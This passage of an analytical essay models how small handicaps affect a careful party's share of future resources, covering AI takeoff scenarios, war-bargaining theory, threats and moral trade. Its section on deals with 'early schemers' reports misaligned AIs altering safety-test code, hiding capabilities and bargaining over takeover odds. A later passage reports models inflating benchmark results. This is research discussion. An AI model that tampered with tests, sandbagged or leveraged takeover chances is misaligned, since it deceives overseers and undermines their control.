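The table uses Hirshleifer's ratio formula for the chance of winning and again supposes that war would destroy 20%.

| Steepness m | Chance of winning, 1% handicap | Share by agreement, 1% handicap | Chance of winning, 10% handicap | Share by agreement, 10% handicap |
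|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 49.8% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 31.4% | 0.003% | 10.0% |
| Infinite | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Bargaining protects the careful party less than it seems to. For every 10 percentage points that its chance of winning falls below one half, its share falls 8 points below one half, so if a small handicap ruins that chance, it also ruins most of the share. The 10% in the bottom row comes entirely from the damage a war would do. If the rival could win while destroying only 1% of the prize, the careful party would get 0.5%. A decisive strategic advantage would probably reduce the share in both ways, since its holder could win almost certainly and while destroying little of the prize.

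Armies save more by avoiding battle when they are nearly equal. In Lanchester's model, an army of 100 units that fights one of 99 wins but loses about 86 units, so it has a strong reason to concede some resources for peace.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that the result of any bargaining depends on each party's power and on what would happen without an agreement, and that both can change over time. The careful party should therefore try to bargain before its handicap has weakened its position much.

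### Hidden strength

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might fight even if a better deal always exists: they may hide their strength from each other, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He finds a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, less persuasive because parties can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots.

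Hidden strength is a particular problem when the contest is steep. Suppose m is 100, war would destroy 20% of the prize, and the rival thinks the careful party's handicap is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. With a 1% handicap, the careful party would win about 27% of the time, so it will fight unless it gets at least 21.4% of the prize. With a 10% handicap, it has practically no chance of winning and will accept almost anything. If the rival offers 21.4%, it keeps 78.6% for certain. If the rival offers almost nothing, it keeps nearly everything half the time and fights the other half, for an average of 79.3%. The rival therefore makes the low offer, despite a 50% risk of war.

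A careful party with a 1% handicap would like to prove its strength, but one with a 10% handicap would make the same claims. Fearon's example is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that AI will make this problem worse. Satellites can show how large a country's data centres are but not what algorithms they run, and developers may keep their best models to themselves for longer. The essay argues for more openness about AI capabilities, but warns that a country might become more willing to fight if it learned how far behind it was.

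### Promises that the stronger side can break

Two parties may fight even if they know everything about each other's strength. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

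In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, no division can keep the peace if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20%, the limit is 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often worsens other disputes by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

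A predictable shift in power is more dangerous. Suppose the parties are equally strong now, but the careful party expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20%. If it fights now, it can expect 40% of the prize. If it waits, its rival could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from a war and won't settle for less, so the careful party can keep at most 36%. The rival would promise it more than 40% today, but would have an incentive to break that promise once it is stronger. The careful party therefore does better by attacking now.

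Powell shows that if the parties are patient enough, war is certain whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in the weakening side's chance of winning. With 20% destruction, the threshold is again 25 points. This assumes that the weakening side can still dictate the terms after the shift. If the parties would split the savings equally, a fall of 12.5 points is enough, and if the stronger side would dictate the terms, any fall is enough for a perfectly patient party. As Fearon observes, the weakening side isn't afraid that its rival will attack later. It is afraid of the peace it will have to accept.

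To connect bargaining to growth, suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. We can then calculate how much the rival has to grow before the careful party's chance drops by 25 percentage points.

| Kind of growth | Growth needed with a 1% handicap | Growth needed with a 10% handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, with the handicap on the growth rate | 5 × 10^47-fold | 59,000-fold |
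| Accelerating (ω = 1), with a one-time loss at the start | 200-fold | 22-fold |

A 1% handicap never gives the careful party a reason to attack under steady growth, because the economy would have to grow more than any economy can. If growth accelerates, even a handicap this small can give it a reason long before the economy reaches the limits of the Solar System. The careful party would have to attack early, while its chance of winning is still close to even. If its scruples forbid a preventive war, it has to accept whatever its rival later offers.

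The rival can avoid this by giving up something it can't take back. Fearon suggests that the parties may be able to solve the problem if they can reliably transfer the sources of military power to each other. For instance, a rival that was pulling ahead in AI might hand over computer chips now instead of promising income later.

Handing over sources of power can cause a war if it shifts the balance too suddenly. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. But Fearon proved that if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the parties never fight. In Powell's modified model, a single concession must shift the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain.

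Agreement is hardest when a project might give one party a decisive strategic advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of such an advantage above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. Nobody could hold a country with that advantage to its earlier treaties. By Powell's formula, a patient party whose chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to zero would fight unless war destroyed more than a third of the prize. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much, but a limited attack on data centres might not, so the limited attack would be much more tempting.

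### When caring about the future makes things worse

Cooperation usually gets easier when people care about the future, because cheaters have more to lose. But Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, show that caring about the future can make cooperation harder when parties fight over resources. In their model, conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more, start with more resources, or can grow them faster, and when conflict is more effective. This kind of contest would therefore be especially wasteful in a rich, fast-growing world of very patient actors.

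The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed that war can be worthwhile even when both sides have full information and could settle. A settlement avoids the losses from fighting today, but each side gives up the chance to win an advantage that would grow over time.

For example, suppose that in peacetime both parties have to spend so much on arms that they grow 10% more slowly. A war would destroy 20% of everything, but the winner could disarm afterwards. If each side has an even chance of winning, war gives both a higher average payoff once a disarmed economy would have grown more than about ninefold. With fast growth, that could happen within a few years. The argument is weaker if the parties are growing towards a fixed limit, such as the Sun's output, because an armed peace then mainly means they reach it later. The argument also leaves out the lives lost and depends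 on neither side minding the risk of losing everything.

Patience also makes it harder to compensate a weakening party. In the example where the careful party's chance falls from 50% to 20%, its rival could let it have the whole prize until the shift. If the careful party discounts the future by 3% a year, this is enough to prevent war as long as the shift is more than about two years away. If it discounts by only 0.1% a year, the shift has to be more than about 65 years away. So a few good years can't compensate people who care deeply about the long-run future. Tingley likewise finds that when bargaining strength is going to shift, war becomes more likely the more the parties expect to keep dealing with each other.

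Expecting conflict can also make trade less attractive. In the model of *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022), the smaller of two countries gains more from trade relative to its size and spends a larger share of the gain on arms. The larger country refuses to trade if the difference in size is great enough, and is more likely to refuse if it expects a war. When the countries are closer in size, trade remains best for both.

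Garfinkel and colleagues compare this with two historical cases. Britain kept trading with Germany until the First World War, even though German industry was paying for a navy that threatened Britain, because both countries depended on the trade. The United States depended much less on Japan than Japan did on the United States, and it tightened its sanctions before entering the Second World War. A careful party with a handicap of 1% or 10% is much more like Germany than Japan. This is another reason to doubt that a slightly larger country would break off trade to outgrow an almost equal partner.

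### Threats

A party can also get better terms by threatening to make disagreement worse for everyone. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. If they are certain to carry out the threat, the disagreement point is zero for both sides, and an agreement saves the entire world. Nash's rule then gives each side half, which raises the minority's share from 1% to 50% even though the minority could never win a war.

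A doubtful threat can still be worth a lot. If the minority would carry it out with probability q and otherwise keep its 1%, Nash's rule gives it

0.01(1 − q) + q/2.

With a 10% chance, its share is 5.9%, and with a 1% chance it is still 1.5%.

Nash's rule takes the threat as given, but the minority would lose everything it has by carrying it out. The threat is therefore believable only if the minority has bound itself to act or doesn't much mind the result. A majority known never to give in would remove most of the incentive to threaten, but it would risk disaster if it had misjudged the minority. The majority could instead stop the minority beforehand, as Christiano suggests, but only by finding and disarming everyone capable of such destruction.

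Between equal parties, a willingness to threaten can affect the split more than a handicap does. Suppose each party owns half of the prize, and the rival can credibly threaten to destroy the careful party's half by sacrificing a fifth of its own. Without an agreement, the careful party would have nothing and its rival would have 40%. Nash's rule divides the remaining 60% equally, so the careful party gets 30% and its rival gets 70%. The careful party loses 20 points even though it is as efficient as its rival and the threat is never carried out.

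Forethought worries that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion. It is also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. It says little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

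### Dividing space in advance

Recent proposals call for agreement before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China agreeing to share at least some future resources while both are unsure which of them might dominate. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares such deals to insurance, because the parties must make them before the outcome is known, just as a homeowner must insure against lightning before it strikes.

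Suppose two parties are about to begin a race for everything, with enough luck involved that a careful party with a 10% handicap has a 40% chance of winning. It can reasonably ask for about 40% of the prize before the race, but it has nothing to bargain with after losing. Early agreement helps only if the result is uncertain. If luck plays almost no part, everyone can see that the careful party will lose, so its rival has no risk to insure against. A rival that doesn't mind risk also has no reason to agree unless the race would waste resources.

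The prospect of a race can shape a deal even if the race never happens. Forethought's podcast ForeCast suggests that the advantages of being first to industrialise the Solar System could affect a grand bargain between the United States and China. These advantages include scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material that nobody has to launch from Earth. The country that would win the race would do better without a deal than the other country would, so it can ask for more.

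Another approach is to turn existing wealth into permanent claims on space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which people's wealth before advanced AI determines their lasting property rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The critic thinks the scenario would be far better than most likely futures, but objects to a permanent underclass, even one that is rich by the standards of 2026. Such a rule would be very favourable to a careful party with a small handicap. If that party were 1% or 10% poorer than its rival when the claims were fixed, it would lose only in proportion, and later differences in growth or speed wouldn't matter. The rule could be disastrous for people who owned nothing on that date.

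Someone would have to enforce these claims, and no court could supervise settlers in distant galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers having superintelligent AI watch over every probe so that settlers can't cheat or attack one another. The AI would travel with the settlers, so it could act even where they were too far away to signal home. However, the parties would have to check every probe before launch, because a single self-copying probe that left without the AI could eventually claim whatever the others had not yet reached.

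AI might also make agreements on Earth easier to trust. Forethought suggests using it as an arbiter that both sides accept, and *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests using better lie detection on leaders who sign treaties and building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Such AI would reassure a foreign government only if that government could confirm how the AI was trained and that nobody could retrain it later.

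### Paying AI systems to cooperate

The same arithmetic applies when the other party is a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to stop it from trying.

An AI that dislikes risk would accept a smaller share. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources, it would accept any share above a quarter. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter argued that if an AI cares much less about each extra galaxy once it has plenty, people could secure its cooperation by offering it a tiny fraction of future resources.

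Redwood Research's post *Making deals with early schemers* concentrates on misaligned AI systems that appear too early to have a good chance of taking over. Under a deal, people would compensate such a system for helping to make later AI safe. For example, according to *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the system could admit that it had altered the code of safety tests to look less dangerous, or stop hiding how capable it is. The article also points out that nobody knows whether AI models really want anything, though some researchers think this doesn't matter as long as the offer changes the models' behaviour.

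*Making deals with early schemers* explains that people have to offer an AI more if it doubts they will keep their promise. If the AI doesn't mind risk and gets nothing from a failed takeover, the smallest share of future resources it would accept is its chance of taking over divided by the probability that people will keep their promise. If it thinks that probability is 50%, an AI with a 1% chance of taking over would want at least 2% of future resources. With a 25% chance it would want at least half, and with more than a 50% chance no offer would be enough.

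Like Powell's weakening party, an early AI has the most influence now, before more capable systems replace it, and people could refuse to pay it once they no longer need its help. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people compensate it later. They would first have to verify that the AI kept its side of the bargain and would spend the payment acceptably. These conditions protect people from a bad deal, but they also give the AI two more reasons to doubt that it will be paid.

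Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs are poorly placed to judge human promises because people have so much control over AIs. It therefore examines when developers should avoid lying to AIs, so that AIs might believe a genuine offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* prefers deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Such deals avoid most of the commitment problem, but they exclude the largest rewards, such as galaxies, which nobody can hand over yet.

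## From a share of resources to a share of value

The careful party values resources for what it can do with them. Suppose a 10% handicap on growth has left it with about 5% of the future's resources. Depending on how value rises with resources, it may have lost nearly all of the possible value or hardly any of it, or its share may be worth nothing however large it is.

### What 5% is worth

If value is proportional to resources, 5% of the resources gives 5% of the value. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, value is roughly proportional to resources, because a second galaxy can support as many happy lives as the first. A loss curve for resources then also shows the share of value lost.

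Value might instead level off. A simple formula for a party with a share s is

V(s) = (1 − e^(−ks)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

where a larger k means that value levels off sooner. If k is 100, a party with 5% of the resources gets 99.3% of the value.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" that might need far less than 5% of resources. A hundred billion people live there at any time, free and wonderfully happy, and Earth is a natural paradise. By common-sense standards this is close to the best possible future, since it seems wrong to risk a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. A party with this ideal could survive a very steep loss curve, as long as the curve doesn't fall all the way to zero. When m is 100, a 10% handicap leaves the party with only 0.003% of resources, but that is still about half a million of the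 20 billion galaxies within reach.

In the third case, nearly all value comes from one rare and exact use of resources, which Forethought calls "valorium". For a hedonist, this might be whatever physical system produces the most pleasure per joule. Suppose every other use is at least a thousand times less valuable. A party with 5% of the resources gets 5% of the value if it makes valorium and at most 0.005% if it doesn't. A party that owned everything but made no valorium would get at most 0.1%.

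Here, finding the best use of resources can matter more than having a larger share of them. If the careful party has a probability p of finding the best use, its expected value is about p × s(ε). Suppose p starts at 50%, and longer moral reflection would raise it but impose a 10% handicap. On the proportional curve, the reflection is worthwhile if p rises to at least 53%. On the curve with m = 10, p would have to rise to 97%.

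### Does value level off?

A limit on value is attractive partly because it rules out some very strange gambles. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) points out that, under total utilitarianism, a tiny chance of a large enough paradise, with extreme suffering otherwise, is better than a billion galaxies of bliss for certain.

But if the total value of the universe has a limit, the worth of a new life depends on how many good lives already exist elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. Forethought adds that if there are already a great many, anything we do changes the total only slightly, and a short section of a curve is nearly a straight line. A party that believed in a limit would then behave as if value were proportional to resources.

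Whether aliens affect the share of value we get from a given share of our resources depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose value is T/(T + 0.01), where T is the amount of resources put to good use anywhere and our reachable universe counts as 1. If nobody else exists, using 5% of our resources adds 84% of the value that using all of them would add. If aliens are already making good use of 100 times as much as we could reach, the share is only about 5%. On the exponential curve above, it stays at 99.3% regardless of how much aliens use, because their presence shrinks the value each option adds by the same factor.

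The Saturation View, which the philosopher William MacAskill developed from work with Christian Tarsney, applies the limit to each kind of experience separately. The first experiences of a kind add value roughly in proportion to their number, but further near-copies add less and less. The value of a 5% share depends on how many kinds of good experience are possible and which ones the rival has already created. An actor with a small share could do best by creating kinds that others neglect. The view treats suffering the same way, which is harder to accept because one more victim of torture would hardly count if enough similar torture already existed.

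The evidence on whether the best experiences are far better than the rest is weak. In one survey Forethought cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most of us would probably not trade ten years as good as the best moments of our lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. This suggests we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments, although we may be unable to imagine it.

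A rare target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors makes cars reliably because it is trying to. But people may disagree about what to aim for. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even two classical utilitarians would share a target only if they agreed on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, they see little reason to expect different people to reach exactly the same answers by reflecting.

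### Trading for a larger share of value

A party that can trade with others doesn't have to persuade them to share its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a common-sense utopia and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Such a trade could work even if one group started with far fewer resources.

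Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this into a simple model in which people bid for space. Easygoing bidders want the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, which leaves distant ones cheap. Those go to people whose wants never level off. Some of them, B in number, have the right values, while R of them have rival values that the same resources can't satisfy. If they all have equal resources, the fraction of possible value that the future achieves is

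B / (R + B).

The careful party's share of distant space therefore depends on its size relative to its rivals for that space, not on its share of all resources. If it has 5% of all resources, those rivals have another 5%, and easygoing people have the remaining 90%, it ends up with about half of the distant galaxies. A 10% handicap on its resources would reduce this to 47.4%, as on the proportional curve.

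This result depends on most people staying easygoing. Very rich people might run out of ordinary wants and turn to the desires that level off most slowly, such as making copies of themselves or collecting galaxies. They might also become more generous, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires now give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. They guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with insatiable wants as in the whole population. If altruists were 1% of everyone and agreed on the right values, they would get about 10% of distant space in the bidding model. Altruists would do better to bargain early, while others are still poor enough to settle for goods that quickly satisfy them.

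Even if both sides' wants are insatiable, both can gain from a use of resources that serves them both. Suppose the careful party has 5% of resources and wants bliss, while its rival has 95% and wants wisdom. Making wise beings blissful as well would reduce their wisdom by 3% and produce half as much bliss as using the same resources for bliss alone. The careful party could hand over its 5% on condition that the rival makes all its wise beings blissful. The rival would then get 97% of the possible wisdom instead of 95%, and the careful party would get 50% of the possible bliss instead of 5%. If the change reduced wisdom by 20%, the rival could make it on at most a quarter of all resources without falling below 95% of the possible wisdom, and the careful party would get up to 12.5% of the possible bliss.

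MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such bargains are common when each side's ideal requires a very exact use of resources. Similar values can be harder to combine than different ones; for example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Large groups can also gain by agreeing to produce something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, they would make only simulations. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so be a thousand times better off. In general, N equal owners gain from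 switching if each values the shared good more than 1/N as much as their own favourite.

A single rival with 95% of the resources would agree to this bargain only if it valued the shared good almost as much as its own. If a million people shared that 95%, a slight preference for the shared good would be enough for each of them. So if the careful party also wants the shared good, it has reason to hope that many people hold the other resources. But each owner would prefer the others to contribute, so the group would probably need taxes or a very good system of contracts. A majority could also undermine the bargain by banning something that only a minority values.

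### What happens to the other 95%

So far we have assumed that resources outside the careful party's control have no value or disvalue for it. That may be accurate if its rival makes paperclips. But the careful party loses less value than its loss of resources suggests if the rival creates happy people of a slightly different kind, and more if the rival creates suffering.

Let h be the harm that the rival does with each unit of resources, relative to the good that the careful party does with a unit. If good and harm both rise in proportion to resources, the value of the whole future is

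s − (1 − s)h = (1 + h)s − h.

A negative h means the rival does some good. The table shows the value as a percentage of what the careful party could achieve if it had all the resources.

| Rival's use of resources | Value with equal shares | Value after a 10% handicap (proportional curve) | Value if the careful party has 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good (h = −0.5) | 75% | 73.7% | 52.5% |
| Neutral (h = 0) | 50% | 47.4% | 5% |
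| A tenth as bad as the other is good (h = 0.1) | 45% | 42.1% | −4.5% |
| Equally bad (h = 1) | 0% | −5.3% | −90% |
| Ten times as bad (h = 10) | −450% | −479% | −945% |

If suffering counts 100 times as heavily as happiness, h reaches 0.1 even if the rival uses only a thousandth of its resources to create suffering.

The careful party loses 1 + h points of value for every percentage point of resources that passes to the rival. With a 10% handicap on the proportional curve, it loses 2.6 points of resources and keeps 47.4. If h is above 17, the value lost is greater than the value of the resources it keeps. With a 1% handicap, h would have to exceed 197 for the same to be true.

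A harmful rival gives the careful party more to lose, but it doesn't necessarily change how much risk the party should accept of losing control of its AI in order to remove its handicap. If the AI would do as much harm with the party's resources as the rival would, the formula multiplies every difference in expected share by 1 + h, so the acceptable risk stays the same. The party has more reason to take the risk if the AI would merely waste the resources while the rival would use them cruelly, and more reason for caution if the AI would be the crueller of the two.

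Harm is especially serious for a party that sees little value in adding more good things beyond a small amount. Forethought gives the example of a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, even if making a utopia ten times larger adds little value. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one of them could hold nearly all the good that matters, but the badness of suffering has no such limit, even a 1 in 10^22 chance that someone fills them all with suffering could outweigh the good. The party that seemed safest with 5% of the resources would then have the most to fear from how others use the rest.

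Bargaining could also cause harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Because she is indifferent to animals, she would accept little in return for treating them better, but she would also lose little by carrying out her threat. If she does, the world may be worse by Bob's standards than if she had never existed.

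A few such threats could undo the gains from trade. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% for good. Forethought calculates that if good and bad weigh equally, the future still has 99 − 1 = 98% of its possible value. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1%, so the future is worse than nothing.

If value has an upper limit, the outcome also depends on whether we add up good and bad before applying the limit. If we do, a little harm can make little difference when there is a large surplus of good. If good and bad have separate limits of the same size, a universe with plenty of both may reach both limits and be worth nothing overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

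### A sure half or an even chance of everything

Two equal parties could divide the universe in half or draw lots for all of it. Each party's expected share is the same either way, but the expected value may differ.

| How value rises with resources | Value of a certain 5% | Value of a certain 50% | Expected value of an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 5% | 50% | 50% |
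| As the square root | 22.4% | 70.7% | 50% |
| Levelling off early (k = 100) | 99.3% | Practically 100% | 50% |
| As the square | 0.25% | 25% | 50% |

If value is proportional to resources, the lottery and the division are equally good. Otherwise, they could be equal only by coincidence. In the third row, the careful party would rather have 1% of the universe for certain than an even chance of all of it. In the last row, the party would rather gamble, as it might if its project needed nearly all the resources to succeed. A party can also dislike risk for its own sake. Under rank-dependent utility theory, which Forethought mentions as another kind of risk aversion, someone for whom value is proportional to resources may still prefer the certain half because they give extra weight to the worst outcome.

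If value levels off early, a handicap therefore hurts a party less when the parties divide the universe than when they draw lots for it. On the curve with m = 10, a 10% handicap leaves the party with 25.9% of the universe in a division, which is still plenty, so it loses almost no value. If the parties draw lots with those odds, its expected value falls from 50% to 25.9%. Such a party should care more about replacing the lottery with a division than about removing its handicap. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that limited wants and the possible losses from conflict both weaken the case for trying to grab a disproportionate share.

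Such caution may reduce an actor's share of resources. Forethought expects people whose wants level off to trade risky claims on distant galaxies, which aliens may already occupy, for safer resources near Earth. People with insatiable wants would then end up with most of the universe. The cautious people would be content with this as long as the others did no harm.

Even a party that values resources in proportion to their quantity has a reason to prefer dividing them, because the parties can gain from trade. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares compromises between two sets of values with a winner-take-all fight. Unless the values are complete opposites, some compromise should give both sides more than they could expect from fighting.

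In the bidding model, suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the right values, another 1 in 10,000 has insatiable rival values, and the rest are easygoing. If one person chosen at random gets the whole universe, the chance that they have the right values is only 1 in 10,000. If millions of people share it and trade, those with the right values can expect to get about half of the distant galaxies. But Forethought warns that a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. Its rough estimates suggest that if a single person could do that, adding people beyond about 10,000 would do more harm than good.

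## Which model fits which AI takeoff

AI development could follow any of these loss curves, depending mostly on how quickly techniques spread between developers and on whether growth accelerates. Four scenarios cover the most discussed combinations. In each one, the most successful party grows 10,000-fold before growth stops, so that the results are comparable.

### A long lead that nobody can copy

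If one project builds AI that can do its own research well before anyone else, and keeps its techniques secret, accelerating growth decides the outcome. The handicap affects only the starting position, but the gap widens as growth speeds up. Under Davidson's equation, a careful party that would otherwise have started level ends up with 1.0% of the total after a 1% handicap and 0.09% after a 10% handicap. The careful party would also lose nearly all distant resources if the leader launched the first probes.

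A careful project that is already ahead is in a much better position, because it can use its lead to take precautions. On a ten-year project, a three-month lead is long enough to absorb the five-week delay from a 1% handicap and still finish first, but not the one-year delay from a 10% handicap.

The hardest condition to meet is secrecy. Davidson's article for Forethought points out that a ban on selling American AI services abroad might send customers to Chinese competitors. He asks whether companies could instead tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology, or buy most of the world's physical capital, so that the leader would own the factories in other countries. Competition at home also matters, because a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade, whereas several competing companies might leave most of those gains to the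 foreign manufacturers.

Some companies already hold back information for this reason. In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. OpenAI made the opposite choice a few weeks later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, published internal measurements of its models' progress, although he recognised that they would show competitors where the company stands.

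### Rivals within months of each other

If several developers or states stay close together, techniques spread among them, and under the same equation the careful party loses much less. Suppose its growth rate depends 90% on its rival's, because they share techniques, and 10% on its own size. It ends up with 49.4% of the total after a 1% handicap and 43.9% after a 10% one. If only half of its growth rate depends on its rival's, those shares fall to 33% and 8%.

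The handicap here is usually worse performance or a later release, and a delay of a few months does little harm unless growth becomes very fast. A party that expects growth to become that fast may also doubt that its rival will keep an agreement afterwards, so being nearly equal today doesn't guarantee a peaceful division.

### One unaligned AI among an aligned majority

In the third scenario, the careful party is a majority with 99% of resources, and an unaligned AI has the other 1%. The outcome depends on whether the majority acts as a bloc. If its members trade with one another and shut the AI out, accelerating growth favours them. Even with a 10% handicap, the bloc starts with 89 times the AI's effective size, and the AI ends up with about a millionth of the total. If the AI can copy everything the majority does, the majority still keeps about 99%.

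The result is very different if the majority consists of 99 isolated groups, each as large as the AI but slightly less efficient. The AI then outgrows each of them. Together they end up with 49% of the total with a 1% handicap and 8% with a 10% handicap. Complete isolation is unrealistic, but a majority that doesn't cooperate could lose most of its advantage.

The bloc needs only some of the 99 groups. If every group outside it joined the AI and shed its handicap, a bloc with a 1% handicap would need 51 of the 100 equal shares of resources, and one with a 10% handicap would need 53.

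This scenario's weak point is its assumption that everyone else's AI is aligned. In an experiment by Epoch AI, models from two companies inflated their results in the same way, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. If systems from different developers have the same flaws, the unaligned share could be far larger than 1%. A minority may also gain by making threats or preparing in secret.

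### Handing over work in open markets

In the last scenario, no project is far ahead and techniques spread freely, but people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI. The outcome depends on how much the careful party gives up to keep people supported and in charge. If it spends a fixed amount on its people, equal to 1% or 10% of its starting output, it ends up with 49.7% or 47.4%. If human oversight slows its growth by 1% or 10%, it ends up with 47.7% or 28.5%.

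This loss is easy to miss at first, because a party that grows 10% more slowly still has 44% of the total after the first tenfold expansion.

Oversight may also become a larger handicap as AI gets faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only 100 minutes a day. Suppose a company's AI works on a product for 99 days and then waits one day for human approval, which makes the company 1% slower than a rival that skips approval. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it works for 9.9 days and still waits for one, so the company is 9% slower. If the wait was originally 10 days out of 100, the handicap grows from 10% to 53%.

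### The results side by side

The table gives the careful party's final share when the most successful party grows 10,000-fold. The careful party starts with half of all resources, except in the two rows about an unaligned AI, where it starts with 99%.

| Scenario | What decides it | Where the handicap falls | Share with a 1% handicap | Share with a 10% handicap | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
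| Long lead, no copying | Accelerating growth | Starting position | 1.0% | 0.09% | Nearly total |
| Rivals within months | Diffusion (90% shared growth) | Starting position | 49.4% | 43.9% | Roughly proportional |
| Unaligned AI against a united majority | Size of the bloc | Majority's productivity | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | None |
| Unaligned AI against 99 isolated groups | Accelerating growth | Each group's productivity | 49% | 8% | Compounding |
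| Gradual handover, fixed support for people | Reinvestment | Spending on people | 49.7% | 47.4% | Proportional |
| Gradual handover, slower growth from oversight | Steady growth | Growth rate | 47.7% | 28.5% | Compounding |

The first two rows use the same equation and handicaps and differ only in diffusion. The exact size of a small handicap therefore matters less than how far apart developers are and whether a lead helps a developer pull further ahead.

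### How far apart developers are

The public evidence from late 2026 fits the second scenario best. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists scores on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Models from four companies in two countries were thus within five points of each other. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the index combines ten tests, and the median score among comparable models was 27.

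The gap soon widened. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported.

Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models trail closed ones. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time, and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

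Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so open models seem to do relatively well on public tests. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

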